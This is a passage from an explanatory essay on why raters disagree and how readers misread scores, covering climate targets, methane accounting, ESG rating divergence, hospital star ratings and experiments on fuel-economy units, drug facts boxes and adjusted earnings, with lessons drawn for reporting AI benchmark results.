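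GSK had a more specific objection to the 2022 edition, which had criticised the drug company for planning too little short-term action. GSK said it was following a "glidepath" with large cuts between 2028 and 2030. The two sides agreed about the timing but not about whether it was acceptable. Timing matters for the climate because carbon dioxide accumulates. A company that cuts its emissions evenly from 100 to 50 tonnes a year over ten years emits about 750 tonnes in total, while one that waits until the final year emits nearly 1,000.

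Hans and colleagues warn that they may have misinterpreted or overlooked information that companies scatter across annual reports, press releases and web pages. They add that a company may rate poorly because it has published too little rather than because its strategy is weak. Looking back on the monitor's four editions, NewClimate Institute (2026) said that some companies that dismissed the findings in public discussed them constructively in private.

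### Adding up national targets

Governments' climate targets have many of the same problems. In *Understanding the origin of Paris Agreement emission uncertainties*, Rogelj, Fricko and colleagues (2017) calculated that global emissions in 2030 could range from 47 to 63 billion tonnes, depending on how countries' pledges were interpreted. They found that simple clarifications of how countries account for energy could reduce the uncertainty by about ten percentage points. Much of the rest came from political choices about how to express a target, which better accounting alone cannot remove.

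Countries with large farming sectors have a further problem, because much of their contribution to warming comes from methane. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down in about 12 years. To add the two gases, one has to choose a period and compare how much they warm the planet over it. According to the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a tonne of methane has the effect of about 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but a little under 30 over 100 years. The choice can change which of two invented countries has the higher emissions:

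| | Country P | Country Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon dioxide, million tonnes | 100 | 60 |
| Methane, million tonnes | 1 | 2 |
| Total with a 100-year factor of 28 | 128 | 116 |
| Total with a 20-year factor of 80 | 180 | 220 |

If Q halves its methane, its total falls by 24% on the 100-year scale and by 36% on the 20-year scale. Governments have agreed to use the 100-year scale for official reporting, which makes their figures comparable, but there is no physical reason to prefer that period.

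Ireland and New Zealand have been at the centre of a dispute about whether to set targets by temperature instead. A country reaches "temperature neutrality" when its emissions stop causing additional warming. Ireland's Climate Change Advisory Council used this aim in the carbon budgets it proposed in December 2024. In October 2025 New Zealand's government announced that it would weaken its 2050 target for methane from farming and waste from a cut of 24–47% to a cut of 14–24%, on the similar principle of no additional warming. The dispute continued in 2026.

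Supporters point out that steady methane emissions do not accumulate the way carbon dioxide does. If country Q keeps emitting 2 million tonnes of methane a year, the air will contain about 24 million tonnes of Q's methane at any time (2 million × 12 years), because new methane only replaces what breaks down. The temperature then rises little further. A 100-year conversion still counts Q's methane as 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide every year, as if it kept adding to warming at the same rate.

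Critics object that this rewards countries for starting with high emissions. If Q cut its methane emissions by 10%, the amount in the air would fall to about 21.6 million tonnes, and Q could claim that its methane was adding no new warming, even though it would still be causing nearly as much warming as before. A poorer country that increased its emissions from 0.2 to 0.3 million tonnes would fail the same test, despite emitting only a sixth as much as Q. Critics also argue that cutting methane is one of the fastest ways to slow warming, so a target that only holds its effect steady wastes an opportunity.

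The supporters are right about how methane behaves, but how much warming a country may go on causing is a question of fairness. Disagreeing about that is not misreading the data. It would be a misreading to take "temperature neutral" to mean that a country has no effect on the climate, or to treat the target as equivalent to another country's promise of net-zero emissions of all greenhouse gases.

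### What carries over to AI scores

When a climate pledge is too vague to yield a figure, an assessor can leave the company out, count it as zero or estimate the missing value. The monitor's 2022 and 2023 editions show how much this choice can change the result. Missing data raises the same problem in AI assessments. The AI Safety Index counted missing whistleblowing policies as zero but left a missing benchmark result out of the average. In both fields, a change in the sample can also change the result. The average score on an AI leaderboard, for example, may rise only because weak models have dropped off it.

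A company's market-based and location-based emissions are like an AI model's refusal rates with and without its developer's filter. Publishing both figures would help in each case. The more flattering figure is easier to justify for AI, because a filter that blocks a harmful answer stops the user from seeing it, while a renewable energy certificate may not reduce emissions at all.

Climate targets differ from AI scores in that emissions can all be measured in the same unit. Inditex, the owner of Zara, now publishes its 2030 and 2040 emissions targets in tonnes. If every company did this for all three scopes with the same accounting rules, an assessor could add the figures, correct for double counting, and get a meaningful total. Even if AI developers published every detail of their tests, nobody could add a gain in coding to a gain in medical knowledge without first deciding how much each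 is worth.

Climate accounting comes closest to this problem with methane, because the total depends on how much one cares about the near future. Once someone has chosen a period, they can use physics to calculate the conversion factor between methane and carbon dioxide, but there is no such factor for converting between coding and medicine scores.

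## Why do raters disagree about the same organisation, and does more disclosure help?

Four assessors reached four different verdicts on Nestlé's climate targets. Researchers have studied this kind of disagreement most closely in ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters and help investors choose shares and funds.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings. Credit raters all estimate roughly the same thing, the probability that a borrower will default, while ESG raters have no shared quantity to estimate.

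If two raters' scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.54, a company that scores 1.5 standard deviations above average with one rater, and so ranks among its best, has about a one in six chance of scoring below average with the other.

### Scope, measurement and weights

Berg and colleagues split the disagreement into three parts. Scope is what a rater includes, measurement is how it scores each thing it includes, and weights are how much each score counts. In this invented example, 0 is an average company and higher is better:

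| | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour practices | +2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Energy | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Lobbying | +1 | 0.2 | not rated | none |
| Overall rating | +1.2 | | −0.3 | |

The raters disagree about labour practices because A looks at staff turnover, which is low, and B counts labour-related court cases, of which there are many. Their overall ratings are 1.5 apart. Lobbying, which only A rates, accounts for 0.2 of this (scope). If both raters gave labour practices a weight of 0.4, the 3-point gap between their labour scores would still make their overall ratings differ by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 (measurement). The remaining 0.1 comes from the difference in their weights.

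To do this with real ratings, the researchers obtained all 709 indicators that the six agencies used and sorted them into 64 categories, plus a group for indicators that only one rater measured. They averaged each rater's indicators within each category and estimated the weights that best reproduced its published ratings. These reconstructions explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the ratings. The first row below gives their main result. The second row averages their figures for pairs of raters that exclude MSCI, and the third does the same for pairs that include it.

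| Pairs of raters | Scope | Measurement | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 15 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| The 10 without MSCI | 23% | 67% | 10% |
| The 5 with MSCI | 68% | 36% | −4% |

MSCI is the only rater that also scores how relevant each issue is to a company, so Berg and colleagues count these scores as scope, although they work much like weights. The negative share means that differences in weights slightly offset differences in scope.

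Raters weight categories very differently, but this explains little of their disagreement. The rater KLD gives the most weight to climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's gives the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. As with AI benchmarks, weights matter less when scores rise and fall together, and category scores from the same rater tend to do so. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explain 75% of the variation in ratings.

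Changing the weights also can't fix disagreements about the scores themselves, and raters disagree even about simple facts. Whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board is a matter of public record, but raters' scores on this correlated at only 0.59. On water and energy use, the average correlations were 0.36 and 0.38. On lobbying, the scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's were negatively correlated, so a company that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

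The exact shares depend on how the indicators are grouped and which statistical method is used. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between raters and attributed all the disagreement to scope. With broader categories, measurement's share rose from 56% to 60%. With another statistical method, scope was as important as measurement. Weights still played only a minor role, so that finding is more robust than the 56% figure for measurement.

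### One opinion, many scores

Part of the measurement problem is a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall view of a company colours its scores in individual categories. Berg and colleagues found that the company and the category together explained 47% of the variation in category scores. When they also accounted for which rater had judged the company, the figure rose to 62%. Some raters therefore scored a particular company consistently higher than other raters did, across unrelated subjects.

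The researchers suggest this may happen because analysts specialise in companies rather than subjects. An analyst who admires how a company treats its staff may then rate its water use generously. Another possible cause, S&P Global told them, is that some raters never give a good score on an indicator if the company has left the corresponding survey question blank. A company that skips much of the survey would then score badly on many subjects, whatever its conduct.

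The rater effect makes it risky to average several raters' scores and assume their errors will cancel out. If one rater dislikes a company, 20 category scores from that rater are not 20 independent opinions.

*Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) attributes some of the disagreement to differences in how raters define industries. Most ESG raters compare a company with others in its industry. Refinitiv puts British American Tobacco in food and beverages, while MSCI puts it in tobacco. S&P also has a tobacco group, but in 2014 it had nine companies, compared with 36 in MSCI's. Refinitiv and MSCI could use the same emissions figure for British American Tobacco and still give it different scores, because Refinitiv compares it with brewers and MSCI compares it with cigarette makers.

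In a simulation with data from Refinitiv and S&P, differences in peer groups accounted for about 30% of the disagreement between industry-level scores when the raters' measurements were similar. When the measurements differed substantially, peer groups mattered about half as much as measurement. The 30% can't be added to Berg and colleagues' three shares, because those describe disagreement about individual companies.

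The choice of rater can also change research results. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, looked for greenwashing at 200 large European companies by comparing their environmental disclosure with their emissions. When they replaced one rater's score with another's for the same companies, greenwashing was no longer linked to membership of a share index, but it was still linked to renewable energy.

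### More disclosure, more disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) found that raters disagree more about companies that disclose more. Their working paper, *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, which appeared in a journal in 2022, covers 5,637 companies in 69 countries from 2004 to 2016. It uses ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of a company's ratings in each year, and disclosure with a Bloomberg score that rises with the number of data points a company publishes.

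Disagreement between raters averaged 12.3 points. A one-standard-deviation increase in disclosure was associated with 1.41 points more disagreement, or about 11% of that average. This estimate compares each company with itself in other years, so lasting differences between companies cannot explain the association.

Christensen and colleagues propose that raters fall back on similar rules of thumb when a company publishes nothing, such as giving it a bad score if most of its industry reports on an important issue and it doesn't. If the company publishes only its rate of injuries that cause lost working time, all raters have to use that. But if it also publishes deaths, lost days and compensation claims, one rater may focus on deaths and another on lost days. Raters can also interpret the same number differently. The researchers could not separate these two effects because raters don't reveal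 which metrics they use.

For example, when the software company Workday adopted new guidelines, its sustainability report grew from 54 to 98 pages. Thomson Reuters then raised Workday's environmental rating, MSCI lowered it, and Sustainalytics left it unchanged.

It is harder to show that disclosure caused the disagreement. A company may publish more because it has expanded into a new business or had a scandal, and either could also make it harder to rate. Christensen and colleagues therefore looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure mandatory in different years. Raters' disagreement about the affected companies rose relative to other companies, with no sign of a rise the year before. But most of these cases came from a few countries, so other events there could have influenced the result. In some countries, such as Greece, disclosure stayed low despite the mandate.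 The researchers themselves advise caution about this test.

The researchers put all ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 but did not equalise their spread, which also affects the measured disagreement. Thomson Reuters ratings had an average of about 50 and a standard deviation of 24.5, while Sustainalytics ratings had an average of about 57 and a standard deviation of 9.8. A company one standard deviation below average with both raters would therefore get about 26 and 47, a gap of about 22 points, even though the raters agree on its relative position. For a company one standard deviation above average, the gap would be only about 8 points. This could explain why raters were found to disagree most about companies with low ratings. It is a less obvious explanation for the disclosure result, because the researchers controlled for each company's average rating.

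Their explanation for governance also fits poorly with other evidence. More environmental and social disclosure was associated with more disagreement, but more governance disclosure mostly was not. They attribute this difference to wider agreement on what good governance is. Yet Berg and colleagues found that raters' scores correlated least on governance, averaging 0.30, compared with 0.53 on environmental and 0.42 on social matters.

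### Evidence that disclosure helps

Kimbrough and colleagues reached a different conclusion about US companies in *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). Raters disagreed less about companies that voluntarily published an ESG report, and less still when the report was longer. The link was stronger if an outside firm, especially an accounting firm, had checked the report. Raters also agreed more when companies made advanced use of the Global Reporting Initiative's standards, and less when the report's tone was more positive.

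These results don't directly contradict those of Christensen and colleagues, because publishing a report is different from publishing more data points. A report can explain what the data mean, while extra data points without explanation give raters more to choose from. The samples also differ, and companies that choose to publish a report may be easier to rate for other reasons.

In *ESG Rating Disagreement and ESG Disclosure*, Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues reviewed 51 studies from 2002 to 2024 and concluded that disclosure can reduce disagreement, depending on the kind of disclosure and the institutions around it. This is a plausible way to reconcile the findings, but they also wrote the study of voluntary reports, so their review isn't an independent assessment of the dispute.

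The evidence on mandatory reporting is also mixed. *Companies’ ESG performance under soft and hard regulation environment* compared 50 large companies in each of five countries and found less disagreement in Germany and India, which have mandatory reporting, than in the United States and China. With only five countries, many other differences between them could explain the result.

*ESG Reporting Divergence* (Cheng, Lou and Yang, 2023) distinguishes how much companies disclose from whether they disclose the same things. It considers 122 possible items and defines the similarity of two companies as the number of items both report divided by the number at least one reports. If two companies report 60 items each and have 40 in common, their similarity is 40/80 = 0.5. If they have only 20 in common, it is 20/100 = 0.2.

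Among US companies that disclosed similar amounts, raters disagreed more about those that reported different items from their industry peers. The effect was small, with disagreement rising by 4.5% of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of difference in reporting. This figure can't be compared with the 11% in the study by Christensen and colleagues, which is a percentage of average disagreement.

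Cheng and colleagues also studied US industries after the European Union introduced reporting rules. In industries where many companies had European subsidiaries, environmental reporting became more uniform than in other industries, and raters' environmental scores moved closer together. This supports the idea that common indicators help, although those industries may have changed in other ways at the same time.

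### Four lists of the best hospitals

Hospital raters also disagree. *National hospital ratings systems share few common scores and may generate confusion* (Austin, Jha and colleagues, 2015) compared four US systems, run by U.S. News & World Report, Consumer Reports, Healthgrades and the Leapfrog Group. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Which hospitals are best or worst?*, no hospital was a high performer in all four. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one system rated highly, only 10% were high performers in another.

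The 10% figure overstates the disagreement if the lists differ in length. If one system names 800 hospitals and another names 50, only 6% of all the hospitals named are on both lists, even when the longer list includes all 50. Healthgrades, for instance, names a top 50 and a top 100, while Leapfrog gives letter grades.

The systems also have different aims. Austin told The Hospitalist that U.S. News looks for the best centres for the most complicated cases, while Leapfrog concentrates on safety, such as avoiding errors and infections. A university hospital could be the best place to treat a rare cancer and still have too many infections. Someone who needs a rare operation and someone who needs a routine one could sensibly rely on different lists. They would be misled only if they assumed "best hospital" meant the same thing on both.

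### Lost stars

A single rater can also change its view of a hospital because of its own statistical method. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance, rates hospitals from one to five stars. Chicago Booth's *Hospital ratings are deeply flawed* explains that CMS used to give four categories, including safety, 22% of the weight each and three others 4% each. Within each category, a statistical model set the weights of the individual measures. It treated them all as reflecting one hidden quality and gave more weight to measures that rose and fell together.

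For several releases, the model gave the most weight in the safety category to PSI-90, a composite that includes patient falls and infections. When the correlations in the data changed, most of the weight moved to complications from hip and knee replacements, which affect far fewer patients. *Rush University Medical Center*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Rush, a Chicago hospital, found these complications now accounted for 98% of performance in the category. That is about 22% of the whole rating (0.98 × 0.22).

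Suppose a hospital is one standard deviation better than average on PSI-90 and one worse on hip and knee complications. With 90% of the weight on PSI-90 and 10% on complications, its safety score is +0.8. Reversing the weights lowers its safety score to −0.8 and its overall score by 0.35 (1.6 × 0.22), although its care has not changed. *Properties of the overall hospital star ratings and consumer choice* found that hospitals' overall scores were close together, so a hospital could lose a star after even a modest fall.

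Relias Media's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated* reports that CMS told Rush its rating would drop from five stars to three. Rush blamed a shift in the weights, but its results may also have changed, since new ratings use new data. Accounts differ on whether the shift came with the December 2017 release or the ratings due in July 2018.

In 2021 CMS replaced the model with a simple average of the measures in each category. According to AAMC (2021), the association of US medical schools and teaching hospitals, the old weights had been unpredictable and hard to understand. The new weights still vary between hospitals, because each measure counts for a quarter of the category score at a hospital that reports four measures and an eighth at one that reports eight. But a hospital can work out its weights in advance, and they don't change when correlations in other hospitals' data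 do.

This case is compatible with the finding that weights explain only 6% of the disagreement between ESG raters. That figure is an average over many companies, from ratings with dozens of categories. Weights can matter far more for a single hospital, particularly when nearly all the weight in a category moves from a measure it does well on to one it does badly on.

### When disagreement is legitimate

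ESG raters can defend their disagreements the same way hospital raters can. Pajuste (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, quotes the rater FTSE Russell as saying that its ratings support alignment with the United Nations' development goals, while MSCI aims to measure a company's resilience to financially relevant risks. An oil company with excellent finances might score well with MSCI and badly with FTSE Russell. An investor worried about losses and one worried about the climate need different ratings, and forcing the two raters to agree would make at least one rating less useful.

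Berg and colleagues accept this defence for differences in scope and weights, but regard differences in measurement as a problem if ratings should ultimately rest on objective observations. Yet raters can also measure differently because they are answering different questions. One rater might judge a mine's water use by how much it takes from a river, and another by whether the mine could keep operating in a drought. Both indicators belong in the "water" category, so the difference counts as measurement. The defence doesn't cover disagreement about a fact such as who chairs a company's board. It is also weaker when a rater doesn't make its purpose clear, because readers will naturally assume its grade measures the same thing as other raters' grades.

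Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves. They argue this would lock in an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage improvements. Raters could instead keep their own methods but map their data to a common set of categories, as *Aggregate Confusion* recommends. An investor could then see whether two raters disagree about a company's injury rate or about how much injuries should count.

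Companies that publish more therefore won't necessarily bring raters closer together. If four clothing companies each report injuries in their own way, raters have to judge whether 12 injuries at one factory are worse than 300 lost days at another. If all four publish injuries per million hours worked, with the same definition of an injury, raters can still disagree about how much safety matters, but they have less reason to disagree about which company has the lowest injury rate. The same would apply to AI developers that each report a different safety test. The evidence that common indicators reduce disagreement is encouraging but thin, and Cheng and colleagues measured only whether companies reported the same items, not whether they calculated them in the same way.

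Raters can also agree without being accurate. According to Christensen and colleagues, raters agree more about companies that don't disclose partly because they all make the same guess. A better test is whether ratings predict what companies later do. Cheng and colleagues tested how well ratings predicted news about companies' ESG conduct in the following year. Ratings were 24% less informative about that news for companies whose reporting differed from their peers' by one standard deviation more.

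## Do readers misread figures, and which presentations help them?

Some of the misreadings described so far happened in print, but many are only mistakes that a reader could easily make. To find out how common they are, researchers have to give people the same facts in different forms and compare what they conclude, and very few have done this with AI scores. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) notes that labels for AI models, similar to the EU's energy labels for appliances, had been praised but never evaluated empirically. *AILuminate* (2025), a paper on MLCommons' safety benchmark, lists among the benchmark's risks that readers may misunderstand the display of scores or skip the disclaimers, and proposes testing the display on its intended users. Most experiments on readers come from older fields, such as fuel economy, medicines and company accounts.

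### How people use AI scores

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), which asked 365 British adults to choose between two fictional AI models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Some participants also saw an energy label from A to G, which gave the five-star model an F and the three-star model a B. The share choosing the three-star model was 4.7% without the label (9 of 192 people) and 39.3% with it (68 of 173). The published chi-squared value of 270 is an error. These counts give about 65, which is still far too high to be plausibly explained by chance.

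Participants then used the model they had chosen, but both options were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Among people who had seen the energy label, those who chose the three-star version rated its quality lower (a median of 5.00 against 5.33) and were less satisfied (5.33 against 6.00). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, which is plausible, but people who pick the efficient option may also be harder to please. Only assigning the models at random would rule this out.

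In the experiment, nearly everyone followed the headline rating when they saw nothing else, but many accepted a lower rating to get more of another quality when they could see that too. This does not show that anyone misread the stars, because the choice had no right answer.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks or decided against them. A low score could stop them from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee they would use it. Those who worked on products or policy often found benchmarks, even those built in-house for the task, inadequate for important decisions. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists, five of whom knew little or nothing about leaderboards. One did not know what the benchmark columns meant. Seven chose models mainly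 on other people's recommendations. Nearly all distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide.

Interviews can't reveal how much a ranking influences someone who claims to treat it as a rough guide, but they are better at finding out what people would like to see. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, gave ten people a tool for reweighting the results of LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. About 30% of the site's prompts concern software and AI development. More than 1,000 consist only of a greeting, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. The researchers concluded that a tool like this can help people interpret the overall ranking more critically. All ten participants used it, however, so some of their caution may have come from being asked about rankings by a researcher.

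An earlier experiment suggests why people might read too much into a single score. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This expectation is partly right for current language models, but it would mislead a buyer whose work falls in a model's weak category, such as science for Mistral Large 4.

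### Miles per gallon

Readers can also misjudge a figure that is accurate and familiar. Americans measure a car's fuel efficiency in miles per gallon, but the number of gallons it needs to travel 100 miles is 100 divided by its miles per gallon. Equal gains in miles per gallon therefore save less fuel the more efficient the car already is.

| Change in miles per gallon | Gain | Gallons per 100 miles | Gallons saved |
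| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 10 to 5 | 5 |
| 25 to 50 | 25 | 4 to 2 | 2 |
| 18 to 28 | 10 | 5.6 to 3.6 | 2 |
| 34 to 50 | 16 | 2.9 to 2 | 0.9 |

The first two rows are an example that Richard Larrick of Duke University gave to Duke Today (2008). Larrick and Jack Soll used the last two in an experiment where they asked 77 students to rank five changes of car by how much fuel each would save. Sixty percent of the students ranked them by the gain in miles per gallon, and 1% by the actual saving. On average, the students ranked the change from 34 to 50 miles per gallon first, although the change from 18 to 28 saves twice as much fuel.

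Larrick and Soll then tested with 171 adults whether also showing gallons per 100 miles would help. A town had 100 cars that got 15 miles per gallon and 100 that got 34, all driven 10,000 miles a year. It wanted to save as much fuel as possible and could improve either the first group to 19 or the second to 44. The first option saves about 14,000 gallons a year and the second about 6,700. Of the 78 people who saw only miles per gallon, 25% chose the first option. Of the 93 who also saw gallons per 100 miles, 64% did. The extra unit helped, but over a third of the people who saw it still chose wrongly.

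Success rates can mislead in the same way. An AI agent that succeeds on a share *p* of independent attempts needs 1/*p* attempts per success on average. As with the cars, going from 10% to 20% saves five attempts per success, and going from 25% to 50% saves two. A leaderboard would show these as gains of 10 and 25 points. Attempts per success is the better unit for someone who can retry until the agent succeeds, but someone who gets only one attempt should prefer the 25-point gain.

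A unit that makes the arithmetic easier can also make people care less about the result. University of Michigan's *Sticky issue with numbers fuels gas mileage confusion* reports on experiments by Anocha Aribarg, Katherine Burson and Larrick, in which more than 2,100 consumers chose an SUV. They usually picked the more efficient one when the display emphasised miles per gallon, but the less efficient one when it emphasised gallons per 100 miles. Their choices became more efficient again when the researchers changed the scale to gallons per 10,000 miles. The difference between 3.7 and 5 gallons looks small, while the differences between 27 and 20 miles per gallon and between 370 and 500 gallons look large.

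These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The town's problem had a right answer, whereas car buyers can reasonably give up some fuel for other things, and the size of the numbers affects how much they give up. Safety testers also have to choose a scale. Violation rates of 0.02% and 0.05% look almost equal, but for a company with 10 million conversations a day, they mean 2,000 and 5,000 daily violations.

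### The drug facts box

A relative change in risk is hard to judge without the starting risk. Suppose a drug halves the risk of a heart attack, a relative reduction of 50%. If 2 in 100 patients would have had one without the drug, it spares 1 of them, an absolute reduction of 1 percentage point. If 40 in 100 would have, it spares 20, an absolute reduction of 20 points. Similarly, a developer that announces "half as many harmful answers" may have cut the rate from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%.

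Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch designed the drug facts box to show these starting points. It is a table of what happened to people who took a drug and to similar people who didn't. WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* reports that people who took the sleeping pill Lunesta fell asleep in 30 minutes, compared with 45 for people who took a sugar pill. A buyer can then decide whether falling asleep 15 minutes sooner is worth the side effects.

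The researchers published two randomised trials of the facts box in 2009, one with 231 people and two heartburn drugs, the other with 219 people and two cardiovascular drugs. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, all participants were aged 35 to 70 and received printed advertisements for both drugs in their trial. One group's advertisements had the usual brief summary, and the other group's had a facts box. Participants answered questions by mail about how well the drugs worked, their side effects and which was better.

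Dartmouth Medicine reports that 72% of people with the box correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of people without it. Of those without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more. Woloshin told WNYC that 68% of people who saw the box chose the better drug, compared with about 30% of those who saw the standard advertisement.

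But the groups differed in the information they received as well as in its format. HCPLive quotes the researchers as writing that "most control participants made the wrong choice" without the data, and that most chose correctly with it. The trials are therefore strong evidence for publishing event rates with and without a drug, but much weaker evidence for putting those rates in a table, because no group got the same numbers in a paragraph.

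A single accuracy rate can also leave out a number that readers need. Suppose two programs predict which of 100 defendants will reoffend, and 30 of them do. The first program catches 20 of the 30 and wrongly flags 10 of the other 70. The second catches 28 and wrongly flags 18. Both are 80% accurate, but their false positive rates, the share of people wrongly flagged among those who do not reoffend, are 14% and 26%. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, cites research in which people were better at judging the fairness of such a program when they saw its false positive rate beside its accuracy. According to the survey, researchers who tell participants how well a model performs mainly give its accuracy.

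### Profits that companies define for themselves

Companies can also invent the measure. In the United States, a company has to calculate its profit by a set of standard rules called GAAP. Many also publish "adjusted" or "pro forma" earnings, which leave out costs that management considers unusual. *Does Pro Forma Reporting Bias Analyst Forecasts?* (2007) mentions a case in which this turned a loss of $1.02 into a profit of $0.01. A reconciliation lists the steps between the two figures. If the company had left out $0.60 of restructuring costs and $0.43 of write-downs, for example, it would be

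−1.02 + 0.60 + 0.43 = 0.01

Miller and Frederickson (2004), in *The Effects of Pro Forma Earnings Disclosures*, asked professional analysts and lay investors to value a company's shares after reading background information and an earnings announcement. Some announcements contained only GAAP earnings, and others also had a higher adjusted figure. Lay investors who saw both figures valued the shares more highly than those who saw only GAAP earnings, but analysts did not. The adjusted figure made the whole announcement seem more favourable to the lay investors, so they put a higher price on the company's earnings rather than simply using the higher profit in their calculations. They did not regard the adjusted figure as especially informative, which suggests that the effect was unintentional.

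In *Are investors influenced by pro forma emphasis and reconciliations in earnings announcements?*, Elliott (2006) varied the emphasis on adjusted earnings and whether the announcement included a reconciliation. Lay investors responded to the emphasis but not to the presence of the adjusted figure alone, and a reconciliation weakened the effect of emphasis. In Miller and Frederickson's experiment, adding the figure was enough to influence them. Both experiments found that the influence was unintentional, so warning lay investors to be careful may not protect them much.

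The reconciliation had the opposite effect on Elliott's analysts. They considered adjusted earnings more reliable, and relied on them more, when a reconciliation was included. According to *Does Pro Forma Reporting Bias Analyst Forecasts?*, analysts who saw an announcement emphasising adjusted earnings rated the company's performance at 31.9 out of 100, slightly above the 28.8 from those who saw only GAAP earnings. Adding the reconciliation made the difference from the GAAP-only group statistically significant.

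*Does Pro Forma Reporting Bias Analyst Forecasts?* also reports its own experiment, with about 48 analysts. Those who saw both the pro forma and GAAP figures made higher earnings forecasts than those who saw only the GAAP figure, which suggests that professionals are not immune. The experiment found no difference between more and less experienced analysts' reactions, but with only 13 to 19 people in each experience group, it could easily have missed a moderate one.

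### Regulation G

In the second quarter of 2001, 300 of the companies in the S&P 500 published adjusted earnings. The following January, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts with misleading investors by including special gains in its adjusted figure and leaving out special losses. Under the SEC's Regulation G, in force since March 2003, a company can still publish its own adjusted figure, but it must also give the most comparable figure under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) and a clear numerical reconciliation between the two.

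In *The valuation impact of reconciling pro forma earnings to GAAP earnings*, Zhang and Zheng looked for signs that reconciliations help investors in practice. Investors who misunderstand adjusted earnings will overprice shares in companies that leave out large costs, and those shares will then do badly. If investors understand adjusted earnings, the size of the costs left out should not predict how the shares do later.

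The researchers collected 2,934 announcements by 1,147 companies from 1998 to 2001, before the rule, and scored their reconciliations from 0 to 4. Only 9% had a full reconciliation table. Another 40% printed both income statements, 32% gave the names and amounts of the items left out, and 18% gave only the names. Before the rule, investors mispriced adjusted earnings only at companies with poor reconciliations. After the rule, the researchers found no mispricing. Mispricing fell at companies whose reconciliations had improved, and the researchers found none in either period at companies whose reconciliations had always been good.

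This is good evidence that reconciliations help, since it comes from real investors with money at stake. The effect of the rule itself is less clear. Investors may have been growing warier of adjusted earnings anyway, after the accounting scandals of those years. The comparison group can't be used to test this, because the companies in it had good reconciliations throughout and no measurable mispricing that could have shrunk.

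Companies also changed their behaviour after the rule. Earlier research summarised by Zhang and Zheng found that they published adjusted earnings less often, and that they excluded smaller amounts and items that were less likely to recur. The companies that stopped publishing adjusted earnings had tended to exclude less suitable items. But the decline was temporary, and Black and Christensen, in *Policy implications of research on non-GAAP reporting*, describe a steady rise to an all-time high. *Happy 20-year anniversary non-GAAP earnings*, a review of research from 2002 to 2022, concludes that regulation and public awareness turned a "wild West" into an important supplement to standard accounts.

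### What each design fixes

The experiments tested remedies for different faults, so the sizes of their effects do not show which remedy is best.

| Fault | Remedy | Evidence that it helps | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading unit | Show the quantity people care about, such as fuel used | Right choices rose from 25% to 64% | Small numbers make a real difference look trivial |
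| Missing baseline | Give event rates with and without the drug | 72% identified the benefit, against 9% | The two groups of patients may not be comparable |
| Missing denominator | Give the false positive rate beside accuracy | People judged a program's fairness better | Readers may need a different error rate |
| Prominence | Put the standard figure first | Emphasis on the adjusted figure swayed lay investors, but its mere presence did not | The first experiment found an effect of presence too |
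| Undefined measure | Reconcile it with a standard one | Mispricing appeared only where reconciliations were poor | There may be no standard measure |

Fixing one fault can leave the others in place. If a developer prints a violation rate per 10,000 conversations, the unit is clear, but a reader still needs to know which conversations the testers counted. A complete reconciliation in an appendix does little to help someone who reads only the first paragraph. Extra detail can also be hard to understand. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI decisions to non-experts, almost all participants understood an accuracy rate, but many struggled with the margin of error on a numerical prediction.

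### Do these results apply to experts?

The financial analysts are the

closest comparison in these experiments to people who assess AI for a living, who are not much like the students who ranked cars. The evidence on the analysts is mixed. Adjusted earnings did not change their share price estimates in one experiment but raised their profit forecasts in another. The tasks may explain this, since a vague good impression has less influence on an analyst with a well-defined valuation model than on one who has to guess next year's profit.

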